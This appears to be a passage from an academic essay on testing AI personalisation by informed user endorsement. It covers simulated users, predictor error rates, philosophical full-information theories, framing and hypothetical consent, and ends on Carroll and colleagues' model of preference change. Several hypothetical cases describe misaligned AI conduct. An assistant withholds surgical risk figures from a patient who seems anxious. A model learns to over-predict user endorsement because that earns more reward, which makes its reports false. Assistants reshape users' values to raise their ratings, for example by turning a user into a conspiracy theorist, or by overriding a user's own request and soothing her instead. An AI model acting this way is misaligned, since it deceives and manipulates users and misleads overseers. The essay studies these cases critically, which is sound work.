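The company can also check a prediction by showing the user the disclosure and comparing his answer with what it predicted, which hospitals usually can't do.

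### Language models that stand in for users

A developer could also give a language model the disclosure, both answers and any information the developer has about a user, and use the model to predict which answer the user would prefer. The developer could prompt the model to respond as the user or to judge on the user's behalf. Either method could be applied to millions of adaptations without asking any users.

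Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested how closely simulated users match real ones. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four language models, some of them personalised, and rank the models without knowing which was which. They then had GPT-4o role-play each participant and rank the same models, using the participant's demographic details and own description of their values and how AI should behave. In one version GPT-4o read the participant's conversations, and in the other it held its own with the four models.

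For the participants as a group, the simulated rankings were very close to the human ones, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear to be, because each rests on only four pairs of numbers, one per model. The simulation given the real conversations also reversed the order of the top two models.

Predictions for individuals were much worse. GPT-4o identified a participant's favourite model 40.1% of the time when it read the real conversations and 32.3% when it held its own conversations, compared with 25% for random guessing. Nobody could have reached 100%, since participants weren't fully consistent, and the model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first in 68.8% of cases. GPT-4o did poorly even compared with that figure, and predicting individual preferences is what matters most for personalisation.

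Some of GPT-4o's mistakes would distort an endorsement test in predictable ways. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first as the best 44.9% of the time and the one listed last only 7.2% of the time, although the order was random. Always listing b(i) before b(0) could therefore inflate endorsement of b(i), so developers should run every comparison in both orders. The simulated users also praised and agreed with the assistant far more than real users did, averaging 3.4 on a ten-point scale compared with 1.2. A simulated patient would probably approve of the softening too readily for the same reason.

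The differences between real and simulated users may be greatest for people like the anxious patient. Real users' conversations varied more on emotional wellbeing than on any other topic, but the simulated conversations on it were similar to one another.

A more basic limitation is that the participants judged the models blind. Even a perfect imitation of them would predict uninformed preferences, including a preference for flattery, which GPT-4o's simulated users also showed. To predict informed endorsement, simulated users would have to react to a disclosure as real users would, and PRISM-X did not test whether they do.

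Kirk and colleagues note that they tested a simple, common method, not the best available. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) cite two more encouraging recent results in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland and was up to 70.6% accurate, about as good as typical surrogates. Starke and Jox, who worked on that study, had earlier criticised the personalised predictor as technically over-optimistic. In the other study, a model that used interviews with each person predicted a wide range of their attitudes and preferences about 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

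Marchegiani replies that the interview study put each transcript directly into the model's prompt, so it is weak evidence about models trained on years of someone's emails. This matters less for AI assistants, because their stored memories go into the prompt too. But those memories come mostly from requests for help with other things, so they are much weaker evidence of a person's views than an interview designed to bring those views out.

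Interviews also seem closer to what users find acceptable. On average, participants in PRISM-X rated personalisation based on preferences they had stated or judgements they had made 74.2 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 52.5 for personalisation based on information such as chat history, demographics or psychological traits. They were rating ways to personalise a model, not ways to predict endorsement, but a user who dislikes an assistant inferring his personality from old chats would probably also dislike it using that inference to predict what he would endorse.

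### When the adapting system predicts approval

The simplest design would use one model to adapt the answer and to predict whether the user would endorse the adaptation. In the softened-risk case, suppose the patient was only updating his will. The model wrongly infers that he is anxious, softens the answer, and then predicts that an anxious man would be grateful. The prediction seems to confirm the adaptation, but both depend on the same mistaken guess.

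Training could make predictions of endorsement even less reliable. If a developer rewards a model for pleasing users and lets it adapt an answer only when it predicts endorsement, the model can get more reward by predicting endorsement more often, whether or not the predictions are true. The predictions would probably become as unreliable as the booking confirmations in Williams and colleagues' simulations. False predictions would also be harder to detect than missing bookings, because users can't find out what they would have said about a disclosure they never read.

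Human surrogates have a milder version of this problem. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Whoever runs a predictor may also have a conflict of interest. Of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported the idea of predictors, but one theme in the interviews was a fear that someone might use them to deny patients expensive care. In the cancellation case, the company makes money from a prediction that customers would endorse the warmth, so it has a similar reason to favour a predictor that overestimates endorsement.

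A developer can reduce the problem by using a separate predictor that is not rewarded for predicting endorsement. The developer should train it on the answers of users who have read a disclosure, and give it the patient's own messages without the first model's conclusion that he is anxious. Even then, two models built by one company from the same base model may be wrong about the same people. The only real protection is to ask some of the users whose endorsement the system predicted, and to let someone outside the company see the results.

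### Which errors to count, and when to ask

Suppose a developer tests a predictor on 1,000 users, who then read the disclosure and give their own verdicts. Of these, 900 endorse the adaptation and 100 reject it. The predictor correctly identifies 60 of the 100 who reject it, but wrongly predicts rejection for 90 of the 900 who endorse it.

| | Endorse | Reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to endorse | 810 | 40 | 850 |
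| Predicted to reject | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The predictor is right about 810 + 60 = 870 people, so it is 87% accurate. Predicting "endorse" for everyone would be 90% accurate, but all 100 people who reject the adaptation would then receive it. With the less accurate predictor, 60 of those 100 would not receive it if the system gives the standard answer to everyone the predictor flags.

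Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally. To weigh them by their effects on users, the developer can again use G, the gain to a user who endorses the adaptation, and L, the loss to one who rejects it. Compared with adapting for everyone, the predictor spares 60 people a loss of L but denies 90 people a gain of G, so it is better if L is more than 1.5 times G. Compared with adapting for nobody, it gives 810 people a gain of G but imposes a loss of L on 40, so it is better if L is less than about 20 times G. Between those limits, the 87% predictor does better than either policy.

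*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* shows that a predictor can be highly accurate overall and still miss most of the refusals it is meant to catch. In the study, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and their surrogates predicted their answers. The surrogates were 96% accurate, but they identified only one of the five patients who refused the drug and wrongly predicted refusal for four who wanted it. Predicting "yes" for every patient would have been 97.5% accurate. Five refusals are too few to tell much about how well surrogates identify refusals in general.

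The system doesn't have to choose between adapting and not adapting for the people it flags, because it can ask them. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, recommends asking when a system is unsure of a user's preference. How unsure it needs to be depends on the stakes. Let r be the probability that this user would reject the adaptation, and c the cost to him of answering a question about it. Adapting without asking has an expected cost of r × L, and not adapting has an expected cost of (1 − r) × G. If the user's answer would be reliable, then:

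> ask if c is less than both r × L and (1 − r) × G

Suppose G is 1, L is 5 and c is 0.5. Among the 150 flagged users, 60 would reject the adaptation, so r is 0.4. The average loss would be 2 from adapting and 0.6 from not adapting. Both are more than the 0.5 lost by asking, so the system should ask. Among the other 850, r is about 0.05 and the average loss from adapting is 0.24, which is less than the loss from asking, so the system should adapt without asking.

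The total loss under this policy is 275, with 75 from the questions and 200 from the 40 people the predictor missed, compared with 500 for adapting for everyone. Since most of the loss comes from the people it missed, the developer should consider making the predictor flag more users, even if its accuracy falls further.

If L were 20, the average loss from adapting without asking would be 0.94 even for users predicted to endorse, so the system should ask all of them. An L that high is plausible for the softened account, which could lead a patient to agree to an operation he would otherwise have refused. For a choice between metric and imperial units, L is so small that the system should almost never ask. One question, such as whether a patient wants figures, can also cover many later answers, so the burden per answer soon becomes trivial.

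All of this depends on r being roughly right, and the system would normally never ask the users predicted to endorse, so the developer should question a random sample of them. If it asked 200 of the 850, it should expect about nine to reject the adaptation. Thirty rejections would mean that the predictor was missing far more people than the original test suggested. The developer should also check which users reject the adaptation, because Gârbacea notes that models can predict majority preferences well while systematically getting minority preferences wrong. If the 40 missed users were mostly people who had suffered complications in an earlier operation, the predictor would be wrong about the patients with the strongest reason to want the figure.

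## Is there a fact about what a fully informed user would endorse?

A predictor can be wrong about what a patient would say only if there is a right answer. The invented table of 1,000 users depends on the same assumption, because it gives each user a single verdict that reading the disclosure reveals. Philosophers trying to say what makes something good for a person have argued about a similar assumption for decades.

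Full-information accounts hold that a person's good is what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, introduces them with the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass only because she thinks the bleach in it is water. The example is a problem for the simplest view, on which whatever a person wants is good for her. The essay traces full-information accounts back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874.

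Full-information accounts are about whole lives, whereas the endorsement test is about one behaviour at a time. Some objections to these accounts are much weaker when a user only has to judge a softened answer, but others are just as strong.

### Two ways to word the test

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process, the person, on her own, repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind at moments when they can affect the desire, and nobody praises or rewards her for the result. The relevant facts are limited to those supported by the science of her day and publicly accessible evidence.

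Brandt's version of the endorsement test would be:

> b(i) is acceptable if the user would prefer b(i) to b(0) after repeatedly and vividly calling to mind the facts in D.

The anxious patient would have to reread his notice several times over a week and picture what 3 in 100 means. If he still wanted the softened account after that, it would pass the test. This is more demanding than a single reading, and it gives his first shock time to wear off.

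By then, though, he would know the figure, so leaving it out could no longer comfort him. Muehlhauser and crazy88 describe the same problem with someone who wants to see a film. She would benefit from looking up the showing times, but a fully informed version of her already knows them and has no wish to look. Philosophers call this the conditional fallacy. We imagine a change in the person to find out what is good for her, but the change alters what she needs. In many accounts the informed person is also calm, which makes the problem worse in the patient's case because a calm patient doesn't have the fear that the softening was meant to ease.

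Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this by making the informed self an adviser. He imagines an ordinary person, A, and an idealised version, A+, who knows everything about A's constitution and circumstances and makes no errors in reasoning about means and ends. According to the passage quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), A+ considers "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want" if he were in A's position, rather than what he wants for himself. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels unwell and wants milk, although clear liquids would help him. The informed Lonnie wants the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids, so they are good for him.

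Railton's version of the test would be:

> b(i) is acceptable if the user's fully informed self would want the actual user to receive b(i) rather than b(0).

The patient's adviser knows the figure and how the patient would react to it at night. He might advise against giving the patient the number tonight because it would only keep him awake. Or he might advise giving it because the patient is seeing the surgeon tomorrow and will ask better questions if he has it. In both cases, the adviser can take the patient's fear into account without feeling it himself.

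The two versions can give different answers for the same patient. After reading the notice, he may say he would rather have had the number, while his adviser thinks the softened account served him better. The formula used so far, in which the user judges "given D", is closer to Brandt's version. Railton's is better suited to adaptations that work only if the user doesn't notice them.

The adviser version has a drawback, because the adviser never has to tell the actual user anything. In the cancellation case, an all-knowing adviser might foresee that the customer would be lonelier without the assistant, and might then want its warmth to work on her without her ever learning what triggered it. Railton's account is about what is good for a person, but a company doesn't get permission to do something to a customer just because it would be good for her. For this version to remain a test of endorsement,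 the adviser would at least have to judge the whole policy, including the fact that the company conceals it.

### The same facts, presented differently

Brandt's test assumes that exposing a desire to the facts has one definite result. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that a person has to represent a fact to herself somehow, for example in words or pictures, and that two accurate representations can affect her desires differently. Requiring the representation to be vivid doesn't solve this, because both can be vivid. Loeb (1995) also raises this "manner of presentation" objection against Brandt in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*.

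The patient could learn his risk as the figure 3 in 100, as a grid of 100 small people with three shaded, or as the story of a woman who spent a month in hospital after the same operation. All three are true. He might want the softened account after reading her story but not after looking at the grid. Even if Brandt required him to consider all three, he would have to do so in some order and for some length of time. Ninety-seven stories of uneventful recoveries would balance three bad ones, but nobody could read them all with equal attention.

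Repetition can also change a desire without teaching the person anything. Dwelling long enough on the unpleasant side of almost any pleasure might put someone off it. Brandt answered that a desire counts as irrational only if the repeated exposure "would actually diminish it". Adrian Piper replies in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that "actually" adds nothing, because "would" still refers to an imagined course of events.

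Piper's reply matters a good deal for users the developer never asks, and less for those it does ask, since they actually respond to the notice. To say that an unasked patient would endorse the softening, someone has to specify how often he reads the notice, in what form and in what mood, and nothing about the patient determines those details.

Velleman's objection applies fully to the endorsement test. A user needs fewer facts to judge one behaviour than to judge a whole life, but each fact can still be presented in many ways.

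### Comparing what you can't experience together

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the whole approach unworkable. He claims that a description can't fully convey what some lives are like, so the informed self would have to experience them before ranking them. But living one life can change how a person experiences the next. Someone who has seen the world can't then learn what it is like to be an Amish woman who doesn't know what other lives are open to her, because not knowing is part of what her life is like.

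The informed self might instead live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that this would work either. The self who remembers everything would look back on each life from a very different standpoint than the one he had while living it, and might misjudge it. He might also go mad, or come to see his ordinary self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that this limited person would be better off dead. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel as saying that the limits idealisation removes do much to make us value things as we do.

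One reply is that having lived a life doesn't make a person's verdict on it correct. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that a version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't accept that as a reason for anyone to give it to him. The blogger gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, argues that Sobel's case depends on requiring an infallible judge, and that a fallible one can still be useful. Murphy suggests that a theory might escape the criticism by requiring less information.

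The endorsement test requires less than living two lives. The patient only has to compare two short answers about one operation, and he can read both in a minute.

A small version of Sobel's problem remains. The word "uncommon" comforts the patient partly because he isn't thinking about a missing number. Once he knows the number exists, he can no longer experience the softened account as someone who doesn't know would. He can only imagine or remember it, and if he has recovered well, he may underestimate how frightened he was. The short-answers case doesn't have this problem, because the user can switch between long and short answers repeatedly and enjoy each as much as before.

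Sobel also points out that a person's informed verdict would change over time, so each person would have many informed selves, who might disagree. The patient could want the softened account the night before the operation and the figure a month later. Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest handling such disagreements with a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Several informed versions of a person would vote and bargain in it. They are writing about coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

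A parliament of versions of the patient would reach a verdict, but that verdict would depend largely on the parliament's composition. If one frightened version sits with two who have recovered, they will probably choose the figure. If each version gets a vote for every night he lies awake, they might choose the softened account. Someone has to choose the membership and voting rules, and no further fact about the patient makes one set of them correct.

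### Why listen to the informed self?

Even if the informed self would give a single answer, the actual person may not care what it is. Rosati (1995), who calls these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, argues that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, illustrates the argument with a person who offends her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her informed self would need empathy she lacks to understand how this affects them, but because she lacks it, she may not care what that more sympathetic self wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and sees no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself who loves chocolate wants her to.

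Rosati also doubts that the adviser is possible. Some choices are about what sort of person to become, such as whether to cultivate sympathy for others or suppress it. To fully appreciate both lives, an adviser would have to change so completely between them that he would have no stable character from which to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine.

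According to Norlin, these arguments apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. Rosati might accept an account that required a person to know only as much as she can. Rosati herself refers to "ordinary optimal conditions" in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

A patient who has read a 150-word notice is still recognisably the same man, with the same fears and sense of humour, so Rosati's argument barely applies to him. It does apply when the patient is idealised further. A developer might say that he would approve of the softening if he were calm, understood statistics and knew the literature on recovery from surgery. Each addition makes it easier for the developer to predict approval and gives the patient less reason to accept the prediction as his own view. Even becoming calm would be a large change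 for a man who is frightened of dying.

People also have ideals that they don't live up to. The patient might want comfort tonight and still wish he were someone who faced facts. Rosati objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives and so can't deal properly with questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are already among her motives. That seems right, but it leaves the patient with two conflicting motives, and D doesn't determine which should take priority. Reading the notice may resolve the conflict for him or only make it more obvious.

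Zhuang raises a related difficulty about things people want for their own sake. In the example, David is miserable in a foreign country and about to listen to boring radio news, unaware that there is a music festival near his flat. The question is whether an informed David would want him to go. If outsiders can't tell, Zhuang argues, the account rests on an unexplained desire of David's and is circular. If they infer it from his present love of music, what is good for him depends on his state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. And if they infer it from a love of music he would have only once informed, the actual David, who may feel nothing for music now, has no reason to go.

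Circularity is a problem for Railton because he hopes to explain value in terms of natural facts. The endorsement test isn't meant to do this, so it can start from whatever the patient cares about. An outsider can work out fairly well whether the patient needs the figure if he wants it only to help him decide about the operation, but can learn only from him whether he wants to know the truth about his own body even if it doesn't help. Zhuang's last possibility is still a fair warning, because the fact that a patient would come to value statistics after a year of medical reading gives him no reason to want them today.

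Loeb sympathises with full-information theories. He sees the appeal of thinking that a person's good depends on something in her, since otherwise she might wonder why she should care about it. But he recommends abandoning the approach. According to gwern's summary, some of his reasons are practical. Learning enough might take lifetimes, and a person's judgement may keep changing as she learns more. Limiting the information to the science of her day, as Brandt did, would make her good depend implausibly on when she lived.

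Learning about one adaptation doesn't take lifetimes, but the list of relevant facts still has no natural end, so the developer has to decide where to stop. The patient might accept the softened account on learning that the complication rate is 3 in 100, reject it on hearing that his own surgeon's rate is higher, and accept it again on hearing that nearly all the complications are treatable.

Brandt's limit to available information is easier to defend in a test of acceptable personalisation than in a theory of what is good for someone. Suppose a trial in 2030 finds that patients who read softened accounts recover more slowly. It would be strange to say that the softening became bad for patients only when the trial came out, but reasonable to say that a company acted acceptably in 2026 if it used softening and honestly told patients that nobody knew its effect on recovery.

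### Is there a rational self behind the frame?

Velleman's objection matters in practice because people often react differently to the same facts. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked patients, doctors and students to imagine having lung cancer and choosing between surgery and radiation. Surgery offered better long-term odds of survival, but some people died during or soon after it. Some participants read that 90 in 100 people lived through surgery, and others read that 10 in 100 died.

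In their 1986 summary of these results, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that 18% chose radiation when the form gave survival figures and 44% when it gave deaths. The wording affected doctors at least as much as patients.

Nobody in this experiment was missing a fact, because anyone who reads that 90 people live can work out that 10 die. Adding information to the form therefore can't show which of the two choices is the informed one.

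Behavioural economists often treat such effects as mistakes that conceal a person's true preferences, and try to work out what she would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, argue that this approach assumes a rational person inside each of us, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts her choices. They find no psychological theory to support the assumption.

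A cafeteria example illustrates their argument. A customer takes the cake if it is at the front of the counter and the fruit if the fruit is there. If he had perfect attention, knowledge, logic and willpower, he would know the calories, the price and that the display influences him, but he might still want the cake more when it is in front of him. Wanting something more when it is close isn't a mistake in logic, so removing every mistake won't necessarily leave him with a preference that is the same wherever the cake is.

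A defender of purification could reply that a person who sees both versions of the cancer form ought to choose the same treatment under each, since both describe the same operation. Many people would agree on reflection and make a single choice. But either choice would be consistent. Two people with the same values and the same arithmetic may settle on different treatments, one on surgery and the other on radiation, because they read the versions in a different order.

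Infante and colleagues show that we can't assume everyone has a preference that is independent of the frame, but they don't show that nobody has one. The cancer results give a rough idea of how many people do. If the two groups were comparable, and nobody's choice moved in the opposite direction to the average, then 18% would have chosen radiation on either form, 56% would have chosen surgery on either form, and the other 26% would have chosen whichever treatment the form favoured. On these assumptions, about three-quarters of the people had an answer that didn't depend on the wording.

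In 2017 and 2018, Robert Sugden and Cass Sunstein disagreed about a closely related standard, Thaler and Sunstein's aim in *Nudge* of making people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden's *Do People Really Want to Be Nudged towards Healthy Lifestyles?* (2017) questioned the evidence that people regard their unhealthy choices as errors they want corrected. A man who orders dessert and says he ought to lose weight may just be making conversation. Or he may mean it and still not want the restaurant to hide the dessert menu.

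Sunstein's reply, *"Better Off, as Judged by Themselves"* (2018), divides the cases into three kinds. Some people already have a clear preference and a nudge helps them act on it, much as a satnav helps a driver reach her chosen destination. Others have a problem with self-control and welcome help. In the remaining cases, people would be content with any of several outcomes, or the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer. Sunstein accepts that the standard doesn't give a unique answer in these remaining cases without further work. He suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people choose when they have to choose actively.

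In his reply the same year, Sugden continued to dispute how many people really want help with self-control. But he and Sunstein seem to agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Sunstein concedes that some cases have no unique answer, and Sugden can accept that a driver has a destination. Much of their remaining disagreement is empirical and concerns how common each kind of case is, which may well differ between choices about medical risk and choices about dessert.

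### "Gentler wording" or "leaving out figures"

A company could describe the policy in the softened-risk case by saying that the assistant "uses gentler wording with people who seem worried" or that it "leaves out figures for people who seem worried". Suppose the patient approves of it under the first description and rejects it under the second.

So far this is only a lack of information, although it looks like a framing effect. He can't infer from the sentence about gentler wording that a figure is missing, whereas a reader can infer from "90 live" that 10 die. His approval of gentler wording therefore doesn't conflict with his informed verdict.

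A better comparison uses two descriptions with the same facts. One might read "the assistant uses gentler wording and, as part of that, leaves out the figures", and the other "the assistant leaves out the figures and uses gentler wording instead". If the patient gives the same verdict on both, that is good evidence of what he would endorse. If he approves of one and rejects the other, even though he could repeat every fact in each, no further fact about the adaptation will settle which verdict is the informed one. Measuring how a group's answers vary with the wording wouldn't settle it for him either.

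The patient might notice the conflict himself and resolve it. If he sees the two sentences side by side, he may say he was reacting to the word "gentler" and doesn't care about the figure. He now has a settled view, and a developer should act on it. But we shouldn't assume he held that view all along, since on another day the comparison might have led him to decide he minded the omission.

Framing also affects the standard answer, b(0), with which the softened account is compared. That answer could state that 3 in 100 patients have a serious complication or that 97 in 100 don't. The patient may prefer "uncommon" to the first wording, but prefer the second wording to "uncommon". Whether the softened account passes then depends on which true statement it is compared with, and the company could use the second to comfort him without leaving anything out. Some people would object to the second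 wording as spin, but giving both numbers together would largely avoid this.

### What a hypothetical verdict justifies

Even if a patient would definitely endorse the softened account under every description, the company still hasn't asked him. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known objection to relying on hypothetical agreement in *The Original Position* (1973). John Rawls had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one.

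He gives the example of a man who doesn't know what his painting is worth. If someone had offered him $100 for it on Monday, he would have accepted. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday doesn't make it fair to force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

Even if the owner would have sold the painting for a fair price had he known what it was worth, a buyer can't take it off the wall and leave a cheque, because the owner was entitled to make the decision and never made it. So the objection still applies when a defender of the endorsement test points out that the owner was ignorant on Monday and that the test is about informed agreement.

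Dworkin accepts that hypothetical agreement is relevant, because a person's reasons for agreeing may also be good reasons for treating him in that way. But he thinks the imagined agreement adds nothing to those reasons. If the patient would endorse the softening because it lets him sleep and takes away nothing he values, then that is the company's justification, and "he would have agreed" is only a short way of stating it.

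The philosopher David Enoch argues in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) that hypothetical consent can matter to autonomy. He separates two things people mean by the word. Sovereignty is having the final say over your own affairs, and non-alienation is living in accordance with your own deep commitments. Enoch agrees that hypothetical consent can't replace the actual consent that sovereignty requires. But it can matter to non-alienation, because what a person would agree to can show whether something fits their deep commitments.

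Suppose two unconscious patients each need a blood transfusion, and one is a Jehovah's Witness who firmly objects to receiving blood. If the doctors transfuse both, only the Witness is treated in a way that conflicts with how he has chosen to live. This difference doesn't depend on either patient's medical interests, so it seems that what they would have said matters in its own right. A follower of Dworkin could answer that the Witness's convictions are what matter, and that his imagined refusal is just evidence of them. Enoch could accept much of that, since he thinks hypothetical consent matters because of its connection with such convictions.

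This suggests that anyone applying the endorsement test should ask which kind of autonomy is at stake. Hardly anyone would claim a right to decide beforehand whether an assistant switches to metric units, and it is enough that the change suits the user. Whether to learn the risks of an operation is much more plausibly the patient's own decision. A company that predicts his answer correctly may still have made a decision that was his to make. If he has shown all his life that he hates being spared bad news, a company that softens its account of the risks also goes against something he cares about deeply, which is worse.

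Enoch had earlier asked a more basic question in *Why Idealize?* (2005). If a person's response makes something valuable, why does it have to be her response under ideal conditions? *Against utilitarianism* quotes his comparison with a watch. We make sure that a watch has a charged battery because we want its reading to match the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the reading itself determined the time, we would have no such reason to care about the battery.

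The endorsement test should imagine a user who knows the basic facts about an adaptation, because a patient who doesn't know that a figure is missing has no view about the omission. The same problem affects ratings. This reason doesn't justify also imagining him as calm, patient or good at statistics, since a frightened man can have a genuine opinion about the missing figure once he knows about it. Those further changes need a separate reason, such as evidence that his fear will pass in an hour and that he will regret what he decided while afraid.

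### Clear answers, and cases without one

The test needn't give one correct verdict for every user and every adaptation, and the critics' arguments are less damaging without that requirement. Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that a theory meant to define what is good for people has to give a plausible answer in all cases, while a method for finding out what they value only has to be reasonably accurate. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* would relax the demand even for theories, comparing them with a definition of baldness, which shouldn't draw a sharp line between two heads that differ by one hair. The commenter suggests that if some informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some another, neither life is definitely better for her. Railton himself says that we can't know in advance how far moral questions have determinate answers.

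On this modest reading, a user would endorse an adaptation if she would approve of it under every fair and complete description of the facts in D, in whatever order she read them. She would reject it if she would approve of it under none. If she would approve under some and not others, there is no fact about what she would endorse, and a developer that claims her endorsement is choosing the description that suits it. People will dispute whether some borderline descriptions are fair, so it will be vague which adaptations belong in this middle group.

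The short-answers case is clear because the user asked for brevity, and it is hard to think of a fair description that would change her mind. Most customers in the cancellation case would probably reject the policy however the company described it, provided the description included the trigger and the purpose. Calling the warmth "friendlier service for customers who are thinking of leaving" would make the policy sound slightly better, but customers would still learn why the assistant became friendly.

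Patients in the softened-risk case will differ. The answer is clear for one who has written that he always wants the numbers, and for one who has asked his doctors for years not to give him statistics. Inferred preferences are weaker evidence of what a user would endorse. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) do not claim that personalisation necessarily leads to outcomes a user would "reflectively endorse", particularly when the system relies on implicit signals. For many patients who have never thought about the question, there may be nothing to infer. Asking such a patient how he wants to hear about risk lets him form a view, and his reply has authority because he was entitled to decide, even if he could easily have answered differently.

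A stable verdict can also be doubtful because of how the user came to hold it. The user in the political-lean case might approve of the leaning answers however they were described to her, after a year in which those answers helped form her opinions.

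## What if the personalisation changes the values by which the user judges it?

Suppose the developer in the political-lean case finally tells the user everything, including that a year of slanted answers has probably hardened her opinions. She thinks it over for a week and approves because the answers now seem correct to her, though she would have been appalled a year earlier.

The user judges the answers by convictions that the answers helped to form. This is preference change, a change in what a user wants or values, caused here by the system she is judging. More disclosure would not help, since she isn't missing any facts. A system that can change its users in this way can lead them to endorse it, even if the developer hides nothing when it later asks them.

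Some changes of this kind are welcome. A good teacher leaves pupils caring about things that used to bore them, and a therapist may help a patient stop wanting everyone's approval. If the test ignored every endorsement that the thing being judged had helped to produce, even good teaching would fail it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an intermediate case. Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the developer has trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied. Her assistant caused her change of heart, whereas the model in OpenAI's lava-cake example has to decide whether to respect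 a change of heart the user has already had.

### A model in which wants can change

Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that rates the result. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest total reward. The reward function, which assigns the rewards, stays the same throughout.

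Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change. They add a variable θ for the user's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates a result, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. At each step t, with s for the state of the world and a for the system's action:

> the action aₜ affects both the next state of the world, sₜ₊₁, and the user's next cognitive state, θₜ₊₁
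>
> reward = R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The same event can have two values, depending on which θ we use to evaluate it, and nothing in the model determines which to use. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates being shown them at +100 each time. No policy is best by both of his standards, which the researchers call normative ambiguity.

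If the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, it will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. The first step loses 100, the second recovers it, and every later step is a net gain.

Whether Bob's later ratings deserve weight depends on something other than the numbers. Carroll and colleagues show that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable.

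### Two policies and two selves

An invented example illustrates the choice. Under policy A, the assistant learns what makes a particular user feel close to it and does more of that, so she gradually becomes attached. Under policy B, the assistant is pleasant and useful but does not change her. The table gives the value she assigns to each policy per period, before and after she becomes attached.

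| | Earlier self | Later self |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | −5 | +10 |
| Policy B | 4 | 4 |

The earlier self picks B because 4 is more than −5, while the later self picks A because 10 is more than 4. Each could read the same complete disclosure without changing her mind.

Adding up the values doesn't settle the matter. With one early and one late period, B wins by 8 to 5. With one early and four late periods, A wins by 35 to 20. In general, with n late periods:

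> total for A = −5 + 10n, and total for B = 4 + 4n, so A wins if n is more than 1.5

The result depends on how long the user stays after becoming attached. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change. If the changed user's long-run average rating is higher than any the system could get without changing her, then a system that maximises ratings as they come in and plans far enough ahead will change her. In the example, 10 is higher than 4, so a system that plans far enough ahead always picks A.

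The same numbers could apply to a different case, in which policy A is a course of French lessons fitted to the user's weaknesses. She finds the drills tedious at first (−5), but later greatly enjoys reading French novels (+10). Policy B is a phrasebook that she finds mildly useful throughout (4). Most people would now favour A, and would think an assistant timid if it always gave her the phrasebook because she currently dislikes grammar.

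### Eight ways to choose

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give a system whose user's values can change. The table applies them to the attachment example with four late periods, on the assumptions that both selves assign a value of 0 to having no assistant and that the user's values would not have changed without one.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Choice | Main flaw, according to Carroll and colleagues |
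|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self present in each period | A | Often rewards the system for changing the user |
| Final reward | The last self, for all periods | A | Ignores earlier selves, so almost any influence can pay |
| Initial reward | The first self, for all periods | B | Can lock in her first preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have had without the system | B | Gives up on helping her change for the better |
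| Constrained real-time reward | The present self, but the system may not alter how she changes | B | Often allows little except doing nothing |
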